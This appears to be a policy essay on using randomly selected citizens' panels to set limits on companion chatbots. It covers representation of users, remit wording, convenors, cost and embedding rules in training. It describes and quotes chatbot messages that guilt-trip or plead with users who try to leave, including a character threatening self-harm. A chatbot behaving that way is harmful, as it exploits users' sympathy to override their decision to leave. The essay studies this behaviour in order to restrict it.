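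Whether a panel changes any rules probably depends most on the authority's commitment. In *What do the public think about AI?*, Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023) reviewed 30 studies of public attitudes, nine of them deliberative. They concluded that involving the public meaningfully requires a commitment from decision-makers, and warned that a tick-box exercise can damage trust. Meta's forum had no such commitment from decision-makers.

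A narrow question helps with the first test but does not guarantee the second, as the Brussels jury found. It is not always necessary, either. The French convention had a very broad question, but its members had nine months and help from lawyers, and they broke it down into proposals that parliament could vote on. A panel that meets for one weekend would struggle to do the same.

More steps between a panel's recommendations and a rule leave more time for interest to fade and governments to change, and give more people a chance to weaken the proposal. The Commission's panel on virtual worlds could at best have led to a legislative proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states would then have had to agree on. The Information Commissioner's Office could make its decision without the agreement of other bodies.

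There are too few cases to tell how much each condition contributes. The three also usually appear together, because a government that is serious about acting tends to ask a precise question and have a bill ready.

If authorities adopt a panel's advice mainly when they already meant to act, the panel may only be approving what officials wanted. The Spanish results support that suspicion, because proposals that challenged existing policy tended to fail.

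Panels do not always recommend what governments want. The French panel proposed a 4 percent levy on large dividends and a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour. Macron rejected both, and ministers chose among the panel's proposals after it had finished. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion recommended more liberal access than many politicians had expected. Irish politicians had committed themselves to dealing with the question, and they let the recommendation go to a vote even though it was uncomfortable. The government held a referendum in 2018, and voters removed the constitutional ban.

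So a panel can help most when an authority has decided to act but hasn't decided what to do. The Information Commissioner's Office was in roughly that position in 2019. Britain now plans limits on chatbots for under-18s, and Canada plans a bill on online harms. Both governments are in a similar position, because officials would still have to decide which features to cover.

Taiwan's ministers had drafted the central measures of the anti-fraud law a year before the assembly, so the law did not originate there. The assembly did show that people who had spent an afternoon considering the arguments still supported labels and heavy fines, and it may have influenced the rules on deepfakes and foreign platforms.

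The panel may also have helped the government answer accusations of censorship. Tang has said that a country as committed to internet freedom as Taiwan could not simply impose censorship from above, and ministers could point to the 447 citizens who took part. But about 90 percent of participants had supported fines before the discussions began, so an ordinary survey would have helped ministers about as much.

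A fair test of the assembly's influence would be a case where it disagreed with the government and the government gave way. The closest candidate is the fall in support for disclosing algorithms, but there is no sign that ministers dropped anything because of it. Neither Tseng and Huang's summary of the 2023 bills nor Winkler Partners' account of the law includes a duty to disclose algorithms.

### The campaign for an international role

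Some of the organisations behind these panels now want to make them part of international negotiations. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to put community assemblies, which would discuss AI locally, and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". It also wants local decisions about AI to take account of everyone they affect. It lists about 30 supporters, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which published the 2023 evidence review, and groups from Uganda, India and Chile. Connected by Data, which ran the UK People's Panel, is its interim secretariat.

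The campaign launched a white paper around a series of events in Geneva in July 2026. Later that month it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum where governments and others discuss AI policy. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

There is a reasonable case for an international track, because the largest chatbot companies operate in many countries and a panel in one of them cannot represent users elsewhere. With a permanent place on the agenda, organisers would also not have to find a willing minister each time. The 11 members of the People's Panel never had such a minister.

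But the campaign is aiming at the UN dialogue, which lacks most of what helped the successful panels. The dialogue covers AI in general, its members disagree about how far to regulate, and it cannot make binding rules. Even if a global assembly asked for a limit on chatbots that profess love and every government at the dialogue welcomed it, a national legislature, regulator or company would still have to write the rule.

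## Should people who do not use companion chatbots set limits for those who do?

Even if a government promised to act on a panel's advice, some users of companion chatbots would object that the panel had no right to give it. Their objection is strong against a ban on romance between an informed adult and a chatbot, but weak against a rule that stops chatbots from pleading with users who want to leave. A panel needs to hear from users in both cases, but an ordinary lottery often selects very few of them.

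### The case for leaving users alone

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict adults' freedom to prevent harm to others, but not for their own good. A chatbot relationship seems to be the kind of thing he wanted to protect, because it is private, the user can end it, and no other person is in it to get hurt. Most panel members will never have had such a relationship, so they would rely on films, news stories and their own discomfort.

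Choosing a panel by lottery is easier to defend when everyone has something at stake. Kyi and colleagues propose that randomly selected assemblies decide on the public's behalf whether to consent to uses of data. Every member of such an assembly has personal data, but few members of a panel on companion AI would have a companion chatbot to lose.

Majorities also have a poor record of judging intimate lives they don't share. In 1958, 4 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. Most still disapproved in 1967, when the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans. Many opponents said they were worried about the couples' children, so a panel member could be sincerely concerned for chatbot users and still make the same mistake.

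The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues studied often formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities. Panel members could easily miss this and assume that anyone who loves a chatbot must think it is a person. These users were drawn partly by the chatbot's constant availability and patience, which no human partner could match. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) adds that romantic companions may support people who would otherwise go without, such as those with severe social anxiety or a history of trauma, so a panel that assumed the alternative was a human partner would be wrong about some of them.

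Panels can also extend freedom to a minority. In 2013, Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which had 66 randomly selected citizens and 33 politicians, recommended same-sex marriage with 79 percent of the vote. But gay couples had campaigned openly for years, and many members probably had a gay friend or relative. Companion users are harder to get to know, because many hesitate to tell anyone about their attachment.

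### Is a limit on the company a limit on the user?

Mill treated sellers differently from their customers. He thought the state could restrict alcohol dealers in ways that would otherwise violate people's liberty, because dealers profit from drunkenness. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) proposes a similar restriction on sellers, a ban on undisclosed promotion within affectionate conversations. The ban would not take away anything users had chosen, since they didn't know they were seeing an advertisement.

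A ban on pleading is similar, because it supports a decision the user has already made. Only users who enjoy a clingy character would lose something they want, and a panel could let them turn pleading on.

This argument does much less to justify a ban on romance. A law against selling romantic chatbots would formally restrict only companies, but in practice it would also restrict users, as a law against selling a novel would restrict its readers. Adults still have a choice if one company keeps its assistant platonic while others offer romance, but if a law covers every company, only people who can run a model on their own computer have that choice.

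### Who else is affected?

The case for letting non-users set limits is clearest for children. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that the Grok app reportedly had an age rating of 12 and over on iPhones when a companion character appeared in it, and that another company, Curio, sells talking stuffed animals for children as young as 3. A panel of non-users has good reason to care whether a chatbot pleads with a 12-year-old. But the panel could use an age limit to protect children from romantic chatbots. Adults would lose some privacy but could still use them.

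It is harder to argue that adults' chatbot romances harm other adults. *AI romantic partners will harm society if they go unregulated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the business could grow rapidly, significantly harm society and become very difficult to regulate once it was huge, as happened with social media. The point about timing is good, but the evidence that companions draw people away from one another is mostly correlational, and even strong evidence might not justify a ban. Someone who chooses to stay single also reduces other people's choice of partners, and few would want a panel to forbid that. A secret chatbot romance can hurt a spouse, but so can an affair, which many countries treat as a private matter.

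A chatbot's pleading usually has only a small effect on other people, such as making a friend wait an extra minute for the user to put down their phone. The main reason to limit pleading is its effect on the user.

### Don't companies already set the limits?

Users have never had sole control over their relationships with companion chatbots. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites earlier research in which technical failures and content moderation left users uncertain about their relationships, and platform changes made those relationships less emotionally safe than people assume. The title of *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) refers to the underlying problem, which is that the company can change the relationship on its own.

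*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, even though they can't perfectly control what a chatbot writes, because they keep some control after release and can monitor how people use it. If that is right, a company that knows its chatbot pleads with users and doesn't change it has chosen to allow the pleading, so a panel that objected would be overruling the company rather than the user.

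Companies already decide whether their chatbots allow romance. That is a reason to protect users from sudden changes, but it doesn't show that a panel may ban romance itself. Users who dislike one company's rules can try another company, but they can't easily avoid a national law.

Not everyone affected opposes limits. One young adult interviewed for *The Real Her?* (2025) wanted limits on how intimate AI relationships can become, because of the risk of unhealthy dependence. Another worried about people losing touch with real human interaction. A handful of interviews can't show how common these views are, but a panel shouldn't assume that users will oppose every limit.

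### How many users would a lottery select?

Suppose 5 percent of adults are heavy companion users. That is probably too high, since only 4 percent of Americans in Pew's survey used chatbots for companionship at all. Each seat on a randomly drawn panel would then have a 95 percent chance of going to someone else, so a jury of 25 would have about a 28 percent chance (0.95^25) of including no heavy users.

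| Panel size | Chance of no heavy user | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28% | 64% |
| 40 | 13% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 4% |

The middle row is the typical case, since the median panel in the OECD's database has 40 members (Spada and Peixoto, 2025, *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*). Panels are less likely to include someone in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, because such relationships are rarer. If 1 percent of adults had a chatbot partner, even a panel of 100 would include none of them 37 percent of the time.

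A panel of 100 would have only five heavy users on average. If the panel split into ten discussion groups, at least half the groups would then have no heavy user. Five people also can't represent the full range of heavy users, from a contented widower to a student who regrets a year spent with a chatbot.

These figures assume that users are as likely as anyone else to accept an invitation. Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of only 4 percent, so small differences in willingness can change a panel a lot. The topic can also affect who volunteers. *Are local climate assemblies politically representative of the macropublic they represent* found that Conservative voters were less likely than supporters of left-leaning parties to volunteer for British climate panels. If embarrassment made companion users half as likely as other people to accept, 52 percent of 25-person juries would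 include no users, compared with 8 percent if interest in the subject made them twice as likely.

Balancing the panel by age, sex and education probably won't ensure that it includes enough companion users. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis et al., 2026) drew 250 simulated panels of 40 from 1,151 British survey respondents and compared each panel's level of concern about climate change with the whole group's. Panels selected purely at random needed nearly four members replaced, on average, to match the group perfectly. Quotas on seven demographic traits did no better, and adding party affiliation barely helped. Quotas on climate concern itself cut the number to between one and two. Companion use may be more closely tied to age than climate concern is, but the safest way to get users onto a panel is still to ask people whether they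 use companions.

### How could a panel include users?

Organisers could reserve seats for people who use companion chatbots, so that they can vote and correct other members' mistakes as they come up. Spada and Peixoto recommend aiming recruitment at groups that existing processes have left out, citing a 2014 Vancouver assembly that deliberately recruited renters after an earlier planning process had missed them.

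Seats reserved for heavy users of companion chatbots would be hard to fill. With a 4 percent acceptance rate and 5 percent of adults using companions heavily, organisers would need about 500 invitations to find each willing user. Finding ten would take about 5,000, with no extra volunteers to allow selection by lot. Volunteers would also have to disclose their companion use, which many people keep private, and some might invent it to improve their chances of selection. Some of those selected would then drop out. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 American and Canadian assemblies and found that young people, racial minorities and people with the least education dropped out more often than others, so organisers would need substitutes who are also users.

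People harmed by a companion chatbot may have stopped using it, so reserving panel seats only for current users would favour people who are happy with their chatbots. Recruiting through support groups or lawsuits would instead over-represent those who were harmed. Organisers should therefore reserve seats for both current and former users, and find them through a general survey.

A separate users' panel could meet first and report to the main one. Thirty or forty users could cover far more kinds of relationship than five, and they might speak more freely among people who won't find them odd. This would mean paying for two panels, and enthusiasts would still be the most likely to volunteer. The main panel could also ignore the report, which would be worse if the users had believed their work would count.

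Inviting users as witnesses is the cheapest option, but it gives the organisers the most influence. One grieving parent or one happily married chatbot user could sway the panel, even if their experience was not typical. The Canadian youth assembly's listed speakers, for example, included a critic of chatbot companies but no companion user. Organisers could reduce this bias by choosing witnesses at random from users who had answered a survey, including some who had quit.

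The strongest protection would be to require more than a simple majority, or to give users a veto. Many guides for organisers advise that a recommendation have the support of about 80 percent of members. In a panel of 100, 21 people could then block a limit, so five users would need 16 allies. Spada and Peixoto point out that high thresholds favour the status quo. High thresholds also can't make up for missing arguments, since a panel with no users might reach 80 percent because nobody was there to explain what was wrong with the proposal.

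Giving users a veto would prevent non-users from outvoting them, but it would also give the final say to people who may already be attached to their chatbots because of the feature in question. Someone who regularly stays up late because a chatbot begs them to might still vote to allow it. Companies would also have a strong incentive to encourage their happiest customers to take part.

A high voting threshold makes sense for rules that take a choice away from informed adults, such as a ban on romance, and a users' panel should report before any such vote. A simple majority would be enough for limits on pleading by chatbots, as long as users had reserved seats or had appeared as witnesses. A higher threshold would favour whatever the company has already built, and there is no good reason to do that.

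### Would users who lose accept the result?

People can accept losing a vote when they took part in the discussion. *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly* (Blais, Daoust and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 100 residents of Longueuil, near Montreal, who spent a weekend discussing four changes to local elections, including internet voting, and voted on each. Members who had lost votes were as satisfied with how the assembly had gone as those who had won every time. Only two of the 101 people surveyed were dissatisfied, and each had lost just once. But the members had chosen to attend, they were more interested in politics than most people, and nobody had to give up anything they loved, so their reactions are a poor guide to how someone would feel about losing a chatbot partner.

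Most companion users would only read about the panel. *Mini-Publics, Lack of Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (2025) tested that situation with 1,308 people in Ireland, who each read about a decision on universal basic income that went against their own view. They thought the process was fairer, and were more willing to accept the decision, if parliament had first consulted a panel that mirrored the population. When people who disagreed with them were over-represented by 5 percentage points, about half of this benefit disappeared, and at 20 points all of it did.

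This could be a problem for reserved seats. If users made up 5 percent of adults but had 20 of 100 seats, people who wanted strict limits might conclude that the organisers had stacked the panel. However, *Is sortition the ideal?* (2026) reports two British experiments on climate assemblies that found more public support for panels that deliberately recruited from particular groups than for purely random ones. The results may differ because the Irish participants learned that the panel leaned towards their opponents, while the British participants learned that organisers had targeted their recruitment. Organisers who reserve seats should say so and explain why.

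Hearing from people on the other side may also help people trust a decision that goes against them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 181 Americans vote on workplace policies and then told all of them that the decision had gone against them. Some had first explored other participants' life stories and reasons, including about six minutes of recorded speech. This group trusted the outcome more than the comparison group did, by 0.71 standard deviations, and understood it better, although their support for the policies didn't change. Their willingness to comply rose less, and that result was less certain. The comparison group saw almost nothing except the vote and the result, so any explanation might have helped.

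The effect on trust was much smaller, about 0.18 standard deviations, among people who had earlier given a long interview about their lives. The researchers suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted more negatively to losing. Users who testify about their relationships and then lose might well react the same way.

A panel's effect on acceptance also depends on what the government does with its advice. In *Scaling Up*, Germann et al. (2022) varied whether decision-makers followed a panel's advice and found that the gain in legitimacy could disappear when they did not. Members of a users' panel could end up angrier if the government ignored their advice than if it had never consulted them.

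### Should minors have a say?

The argument from liberty is weakest for minors, because almost everyone accepts limiting what minors can do for their own good. Proposed limits most often concern minors, who have the least say in them. The Meta forum recruited only adults, and the youngest members of the Canadian assembly were 17.

Young people seem to notice this kind of absence. When Kalayci and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary assembly members, respondents aged 16 to 29 were about 21 percentage points less likely to pick someone from a different age group, and no other age group cared as much. Young people can also improve a rule. The Canadian members warned that age checks could push people towards less moderated services, a risk adults might not think of.

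A separate youth panel is probably better than a few teenagers among dozens of adults. In Ireland, 35 children aged 7 to 17 held their own assembly on biodiversity loss in 2022 alongside the adult one. A youth panel on companion AI would be harder to run. Organisers would need parents' permission, which would tend to exclude teenagers who hide their chatbot use, and they would have to decide how to discuss sexual role play with 13-year-olds. Teenagers also could not speak for a 3-year-old with a talking toy, so for young children a panel would have to rely on parents and specialists.

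Adults should still make the final decision, since a 14-year-old who is attached to a chatbot may not be the best judge of whether it is safe. But the adults should have to explain publicly why they rejected any of the youth panel's recommendations.

### Can one product follow one country's panel?

The Meta forum and the Global Dialogues both suggest that opinion varies between countries. If a company applied an American panel's rules everywhere, users in Brazil would be subject to limits that no Brazilian had helped choose. That is already true of the rules American companies write themselves, so a panel wouldn't make the problem worse. But it would be wrong to call the panel's rules the public's decision.

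Following a separate panel in each country would respect local opinion but could harm minorities. More than 60 countries still criminalise consensual same-sex relations. A panel in one of them might forbid a man from having a romantic conversation with a male character, which for some users may be the only safe way to be open about their sexuality. A company that had promised to adopt every national panel's answer would be committed to enforcing that ban.

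It would be safer for companies to treat the two kinds of rule differently. They could apply a ban on pleading worldwide even if only a few panels asked for it, because users who want a clingy character could still choose one. A ban on romance for informed adults should apply, at most, in the country whose panel recommended it, and a company should be free to reject the ban where the law allows.

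## What would a panel have to be asked for its answer to be usable?

A company can only stop its chatbots from pleading if it knows which messages count as pleading. Almost any panel would agree that "chatbots should not be manipulative", but almost any company could accept that recommendation without changing its chatbots' replies. A developer could check replies against a more specific rule, such as "a companion must not use guilt or claims of its own suffering to keep a user who says goodbye". Whether members write a rule this specific depends largely on what the convenor asks them and how long they have for each feature.

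### Why do broad questions get broad answers?

In 2020, Climate Assembly UK asked 108 people how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (Elstub, Carrick and colleagues, 2021) argues that the six weekends they met for were not enough. To get through the agenda, the organisers split the members into three topic groups for most of two weekends, and only about a third of the members voted on some of the recommendations. One member objected that the public would think he had backed proposals on homes and farming, when he had heard none of the evidence behind them. Members also felt less influential as the assembly went on. On a scale from 1 (most influence) to 5 (least), their average answer went from 2.12 after the first weekend to 3.01 after the third.

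Adding a weekend doesn't solve the problem. Scotland's Climate Assembly met over seven weekends, and an evaluation published by the Scottish Government found that many members still felt rushed when they wrote their recommendations. An earlier Scottish assembly considered the future of the whole country. Newcastle University (2022) reports that this remit was too broad for the organisers to supply expertise on every topic, and that officials might struggle to turn the assembly's wide-ranging recommendations into policy.

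Meta's 2023 forum asked a similar question: "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" People given a weekend to answer that will produce general principles. The forum got specific results only because the organisers had written 38 proposals in advance, so the organisers, rather than the participants, chose the specifics.

### How can a convenor settle the outcome?

A narrow question has the opposite problem, because the convenor has already made some of the decisions. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, describe this happening in the European Commission's panel on virtual worlds and Belgium's panel on AI. The Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left little room for a member who doubted that Europe should develop them. The organisers showed a promotional film about Renault's "industrial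 metaverse" and invited nobody to criticise it. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation.

In Belgium, the organisers worried that members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the experts for the last one to "re-balance" the discussion. Petit and Oleart conclude that both panels lent public approval to policies that industry had already shaped. They attended every session, but they had no second panel that heard different experts, so they can't show that members would otherwise have recommended something else. Changing the experts because of members' opinions is hard to defend even if it didn't affect the recommendations.

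The wording of a question can have the same effect as the choice of witnesses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* gives one of the questions for Meta's 2024 forum as "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" A participant who thought a chatbot should never send the first message could have expressed that view only by rejecting the question's premise.

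The organisers of an Australian jury on AI in healthcare asked "under what circumstances, if any," health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease, so jurors could answer "none". As a further safeguard, Elstub and colleagues suggest that the convenor choose the policy area and the members settle the precise agenda once they have learned something about it. For companion AI, a regulator could name three features and let members add a fourth, which could show whether the regulator had left out something they all wanted to discuss.

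### Who should convene the panel?

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A regulator or an independent body would have different reasons for holding a panel than these companies, and different temptations.

| Convenor | Why it would hold a panel | Likely bias | What it can do with the answer |
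|---|---|---|---|
| Company | To learn what users will accept and to look responsible | Takes the product for granted | Change its own chatbot quickly, or ignore the result |
| Regulator | To settle a question before it writes a rule | Favours options that fit its powers and plans | Apply a rule to every company, where the law allows |
| University or charity | To do research or advance a cause | Favours questions that interest its funders | Publish the result and try to persuade others |

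Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* argues that a company should not commission and fund a democratic process for regulating its own industry, and compares this to an oil company doing so. The conflict of interest is especially strong for goodbyes, because a company that sells subscriptions or advertising may gain when users stay longer. Meta also describes using "industry experts" to answer participants' questions, correct misinformation and introduce trade-offs. Those experts may be fair, but a panel on pleading would need someone in that role who doesn't depend on the industry.

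Several companies could share a panel. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes a forum on AI agents that Stanford announced with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. No single company can easily control such a forum, but all of them may prefer loose limits.

A regulator is the best body to convene a panel on a rule about goodbyes, provided that it doesn't also choose the witnesses. Ireland shows that a government can be quite closely involved in a panel without ruining it. The prime minister appoints both the chair and the secretary of each citizens' assembly, which Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, finds hard to reconcile with the OECD's advice that a separate team should run the process. Irish civil servants reply that the public already trusts them to run other important institutions. The assembly on abortion went further than many politicians expected,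 so the arrangement doesn't guarantee a convenient answer. But companies would lobby a chatbot regulator throughout, so it would be safer to have the witnesses chosen by a separate group that includes a companion maker, a critic and a current user.

The organisers should also publish the name of everyone who influenced the design. This is easy to neglect. In *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026) assessed the Australian healthcare jury, which they had mostly run themselves, against 77 criteria. It met 67 and failed three, including the one on publishing who had influenced the design.

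### What should the remit contain?

DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023) advises organisers to state the trade-off, to avoid questions with a yes-or-no answer and never to combine two questions in one. A remit for companion AI could therefore ask three things separately:

- When, if ever, may a companion try to keep a user who wants to leave?
- When, if ever, may it send a message the user didn't ask for?
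- When, if ever, may it claim to have feelings?

A short note under the first question would explain that some users enjoy a character who is sorry to see them go, and that others find that this makes it harder to leave.

Three features are enough to fill the panel's time. Two weekends provide about 24 working hours. If members spend eight of them learning, they have 16 left, or just over five hours per feature. They need to answer separately for adults and minors, because the argument for leaving adults free to choose is much weaker for a 13-year-old. That leaves a little over two and a half hours for each answer. With six features, they would have 80 minutes.

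Members should also be able to distinguish a ban from an off-by-default setting. For each feature and age group, they could choose to ban the feature, keep it off unless the user turns it on, or allow it from the start. The convenor has to say in advance how it will count the votes, because the method can change the result. For example, 17 of 40 members might want to ban chatbots from pleading with adults, while 12 want pleading off by default and 11 would allow it. The ban has the most votes, although 23 members chose something else. But 29 want pleading to be at least off by default, so that is the strictest limit with majority support. Counting this way works because the options run from strict to lenient, and someone who wants a ban would presumably prefer off by default to no limit. For romance between adults and chatbots, the convenor could count the same way but require more than a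 simple majority for a ban.

### What should members see and try?

Most members will never have said goodbye to an AI companion, so an hour of supervised use would help. Each could chat with two versions of the same character, one that pleads when they try to leave and one that just says good night. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes of conversation was enough for a teasing reply to keep people chatting after they said goodbye, so some members would probably want to stay too.

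A short trial would still mislead members, because they would see a companion's charm but little of the dependence. In the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots became less engaging relative to cold ones while people's attachment to them grew. Members could use a companion between weekends instead, but this might leave a lonely member with a habit that outlasts the panel, so it would have to be voluntary and members would need someone to talk to about it.

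A demonstration doesn't replace an explanation either. The panel on virtual worlds held its second weekend inside one, with an avatar for each member, but in the last working session of the third weekend, someone still asked for a definition of the metaverse.

Transcripts from real users would show what a single session can't, such as how a character says goodbye after a year. But they could sway the panel as much as a live witness. The organisers should therefore choose them at random, including dull ones, from conversations that current and former users have donated, and remove identifying details. They could also hold provisional votes before and after members read the transcripts. If ten people changed sides because of one harrowing transcript, the facilitator could ask how common such cases are before the discussion moved on. Ireland's assemblies offer another model, with site visits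 and an advisory group of people with lived experience of the issue alongside the expert group.

### What may AI tools do?

AI could save the organisers a lot of work. Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish tools that support members' reasoning from tools that replace it. They approve of live translation and captions, of turning a dense briefing into a podcast or video, and of first-draft summaries that a facilitator checks and the group revises. They are wary of software that weighs competing arguments for members or writes their contributions. Some practitioners complain that a model puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and what they said when it summarises their discussion and presents the summary back to them as the group's own view.

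The main danger in a summary is leaving out the people who disagreed. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI in deliberation but accept that language models often under-represent minority views. On a panel about companion AI, the minority might be the only two members who have an AI companion. Humans should therefore count the votes and let dissenters write their own reasons.

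Having a chatbot play a companion user would be especially misleading on this panel, even if organisers can't find enough real users. Chwalisz and colleagues list simulated witnesses among the harmful uses of AI. Members who questioned the chatbot would learn only what a language model predicts a user would say, and the model might come from a company whose products they are judging.

### How do members turn "manipulative" into a rule?

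The facilitator could begin by asking each member for an example of a manipulative chatbot. One might mention flattery, another hidden advertising, and a third a character that begs the user to stay. The members would then set aside the complaints that have nothing to do with the user leaving.

Panel members would then have to say what is wrong with a chatbot begging a user to stay. Delaying the user can't be the whole problem, because a reminder to take medicine does that too. They might decide that the company is exploiting the user's sympathy for something that may not be able to suffer. They could then word the rule in terms of "guilt" and "claims of its own suffering", and restrict it to users who say goodbye so that developers know when it applies.

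This wording leaves out replies that keep people in a conversation by making them curious rather than guilty. One such reply, an offer of "one more thing", kept people longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. If the members want to stop that as well, they need a second rule with its own reason and its own vote. Otherwise a company could obey the first rule and switch to the more effective technique.

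The recommendations on virtual worlds helpfully had separate entries for who should act, what they should do and why. A rule about conversation also needs examples, because people, including officials, can agree on a sentence and apply it differently. Junius (2025) points out in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* that recommendations sometimes fail because officials misread them without bad intent. The finished record might look like this (the votes are invented).

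| Part | Goodbye rule |
|---|---|
| Rule | A companion must not use guilt or claims of its own suffering to keep a user who says goodbye. |
| Reason | The user has decided to leave, and a company should not use their sympathy to change their mind. |
| Breaks it | "I'll be miserable all night if you go." |
| Breaks it | "After everything I've done for you, you're leaving?" |
| Breaks it | A role-play character threatens to hurt itself if the user logs off. |
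| Does not break it | "Good night. I enjoyed our chat." |
| Does not break it | "Before you go, you wanted a reminder about your tablets." |
| Does not break it | A character in a story grieves for a friend while the user shows no sign of leaving. |
| Exception | Adults may turn on a clingy character, but not one that threatens self-harm. |
| Votes, adults | 17 for a ban, 12 for off by default, 11 for allowing it. Result: off by default. |
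| Votes, minors | 36 for a ban, 4 for off by default. Result: banned. |

The members should have the final say over every line, and anyone outvoted should be free to add a minority report. Both are among the OECD's criteria, which Frost and colleagues adapted for juries. Legislators can also use the size of the minority to judge whether a rule is likely to last. The rule for minors would probably survive a change of government, but the rule for adults is a compromise that was the first choice of only 12 people.

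### Which goodbyes are hard cases?

A user who has been talking about wanting to die writes, "Thank you for everything. Goodbye." A rule against any attempt to keep a departing user would require the chatbot to let them leave. The goodbye rule forbids only two methods of keeping them, so the chatbot could still ask directly whether they are in danger, give them the number of a crisis line and urge them to stay in the conversation while they contact someone.

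Members would then have to decide whether the chatbot may also say "Please don't, I couldn't bear to lose you." Some would allow anything that might save a life. Others would worry that a chatbot's claims of grief could make a person who already feels like a burden feel worse. Before it votes, the panel should ask clinicians which response is most likely to help. If the clinicians don't know, members could keep the ban on guilt and claimed suffering even here, because the chatbot has other ways to hold the person's attention.

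The chatbot will also misjudge some people, perhaps by treating a tired joke as a threat or missing a real one. Panel members can say which mistake is worse, and most would surely accept some unnecessary questions. But they should require a sign of danger in the conversation and an offer of outside help. Otherwise, a company could describe ordinary pleading as concern for the user's safety.

**The chatbot begs the user to stay without giving a reason.** "Wait, please don't go!", a message from the companion app Nomi, implies distress but doesn't mention suffering or blame the user. A panel could reasonably decide either way. It should add the message to the list of examples, because developers will face this case more often than any other.

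An hour after a user says goodbye, a notification arrives saying that the character has been crying. Read literally, a rule against trying to "keep" a user wouldn't cover this message, because the user has already left. If members object to it for the same reason they object to keeping a user, they could change "keep" to "keep or bring back". They could also say how the rule applies to users who close the app without saying goodbye.

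### How long would it take, and what would it cost?

Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, or roughly £800 per member per weekend. France's climate convention cost about €5.4 million for 150 people and seven sessions, or about €5,100 per member per session. A panel of 40 meeting for three weekends would therefore cost roughly £100,000 at the British rate and a little over £500,000 at the French rate. The lower figure is optimistic, because half of the British weekends were online and a small panel still has to pay for recruitment, evidence and staff.

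Juries are smaller. The Australian one had 28 members, recruited through invitations to 6,000 households. They spent 15 days learning online at their own pace and three days together in Sydney, which is probably enough to consider two or three features of companion AI.

Meeting entirely online would be cheaper. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford platform that Meta's forums used, which makes two-hour sessions on a single narrow question affordable. It cites a Finnish trial in which people's opinions shifted by similar amounts whether they met in person, on video with a human moderator, or on the automated platform. But those participants did not have to agree on a text. Online groups also lose the meals and coffee breaks where people get to know one another, which may matter more when 40 strangers have to agree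 on the word "guilt".

The more serious objection is that products change faster than panels can report. Parliament announced Climate Assembly UK in June 2019 and received its report in September 2020, after a pandemic delay. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and brought it back within days. If a panel took 15 months to judge one version of a chatbot, that version would no longer exist when the panel reported.

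The goodbye rule avoids some of this problem because it describes how a company treats a person, not how a product works. It would apply equally to a companion that speaks or appears in a headset, while a rule about the size of a "leave chat" button would become outdated much sooner. New products will still create hard cases, so somebody has to keep the list of examples up to date.

A standing panel could do it. Brussels and Milan both launched permanent climate assemblies in 2023, according to CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025). The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent system since 2019, in which a citizens' council chooses topics and separate assemblies discuss them. The regional parliament must consider their recommendations and explain any it rejects. Junius found that this division of work helps protect the system from powerful interests,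 but that its complicated procedures still leave openings, and the press hardly covers it. A permanent panel on chatbots would be an obvious target for companies, which would know where to find it and what it was likely to discuss next.

Scheduled reviews give companies less time to win over the members, but they depend on someone calling the next meeting. Ireland has no law that requires its assemblies, and Saintraint notes that the current government has not convened one. The regulator should commit to a date and budget for the next meeting before the first panel meets. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* recommends a public response to every recommendation and progress reports after three months and then every six months. Each report could include the messages that developers and users have argued about since the last one.

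For a single subject like companion AI, the best arrangement is probably a full panel every two years, with short online sessions in between. In a session, a mix of former panel members and new ones could spend two hours deciding whether five disputed messages break the goodbye rule. They could add examples to the rule but not change it, so a company that wanted to weaken it would have to wait for the next full panel to make its case.

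## How can a panel's rule be built into a model's training?

If a developer trains a model to follow the goodbye rule, every product that runs on the model starts out with it. Pasting the rule into a chatbot's system prompt would be quicker, but whoever writes the prompt can also delete the rule, and a company that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to. Developers have already used public opinion to train a model and to revise a model specification. The hard parts are turning people's words into training material without changing their meaning, and checking that the model has learned what they meant.

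### How do people's statements become principles?

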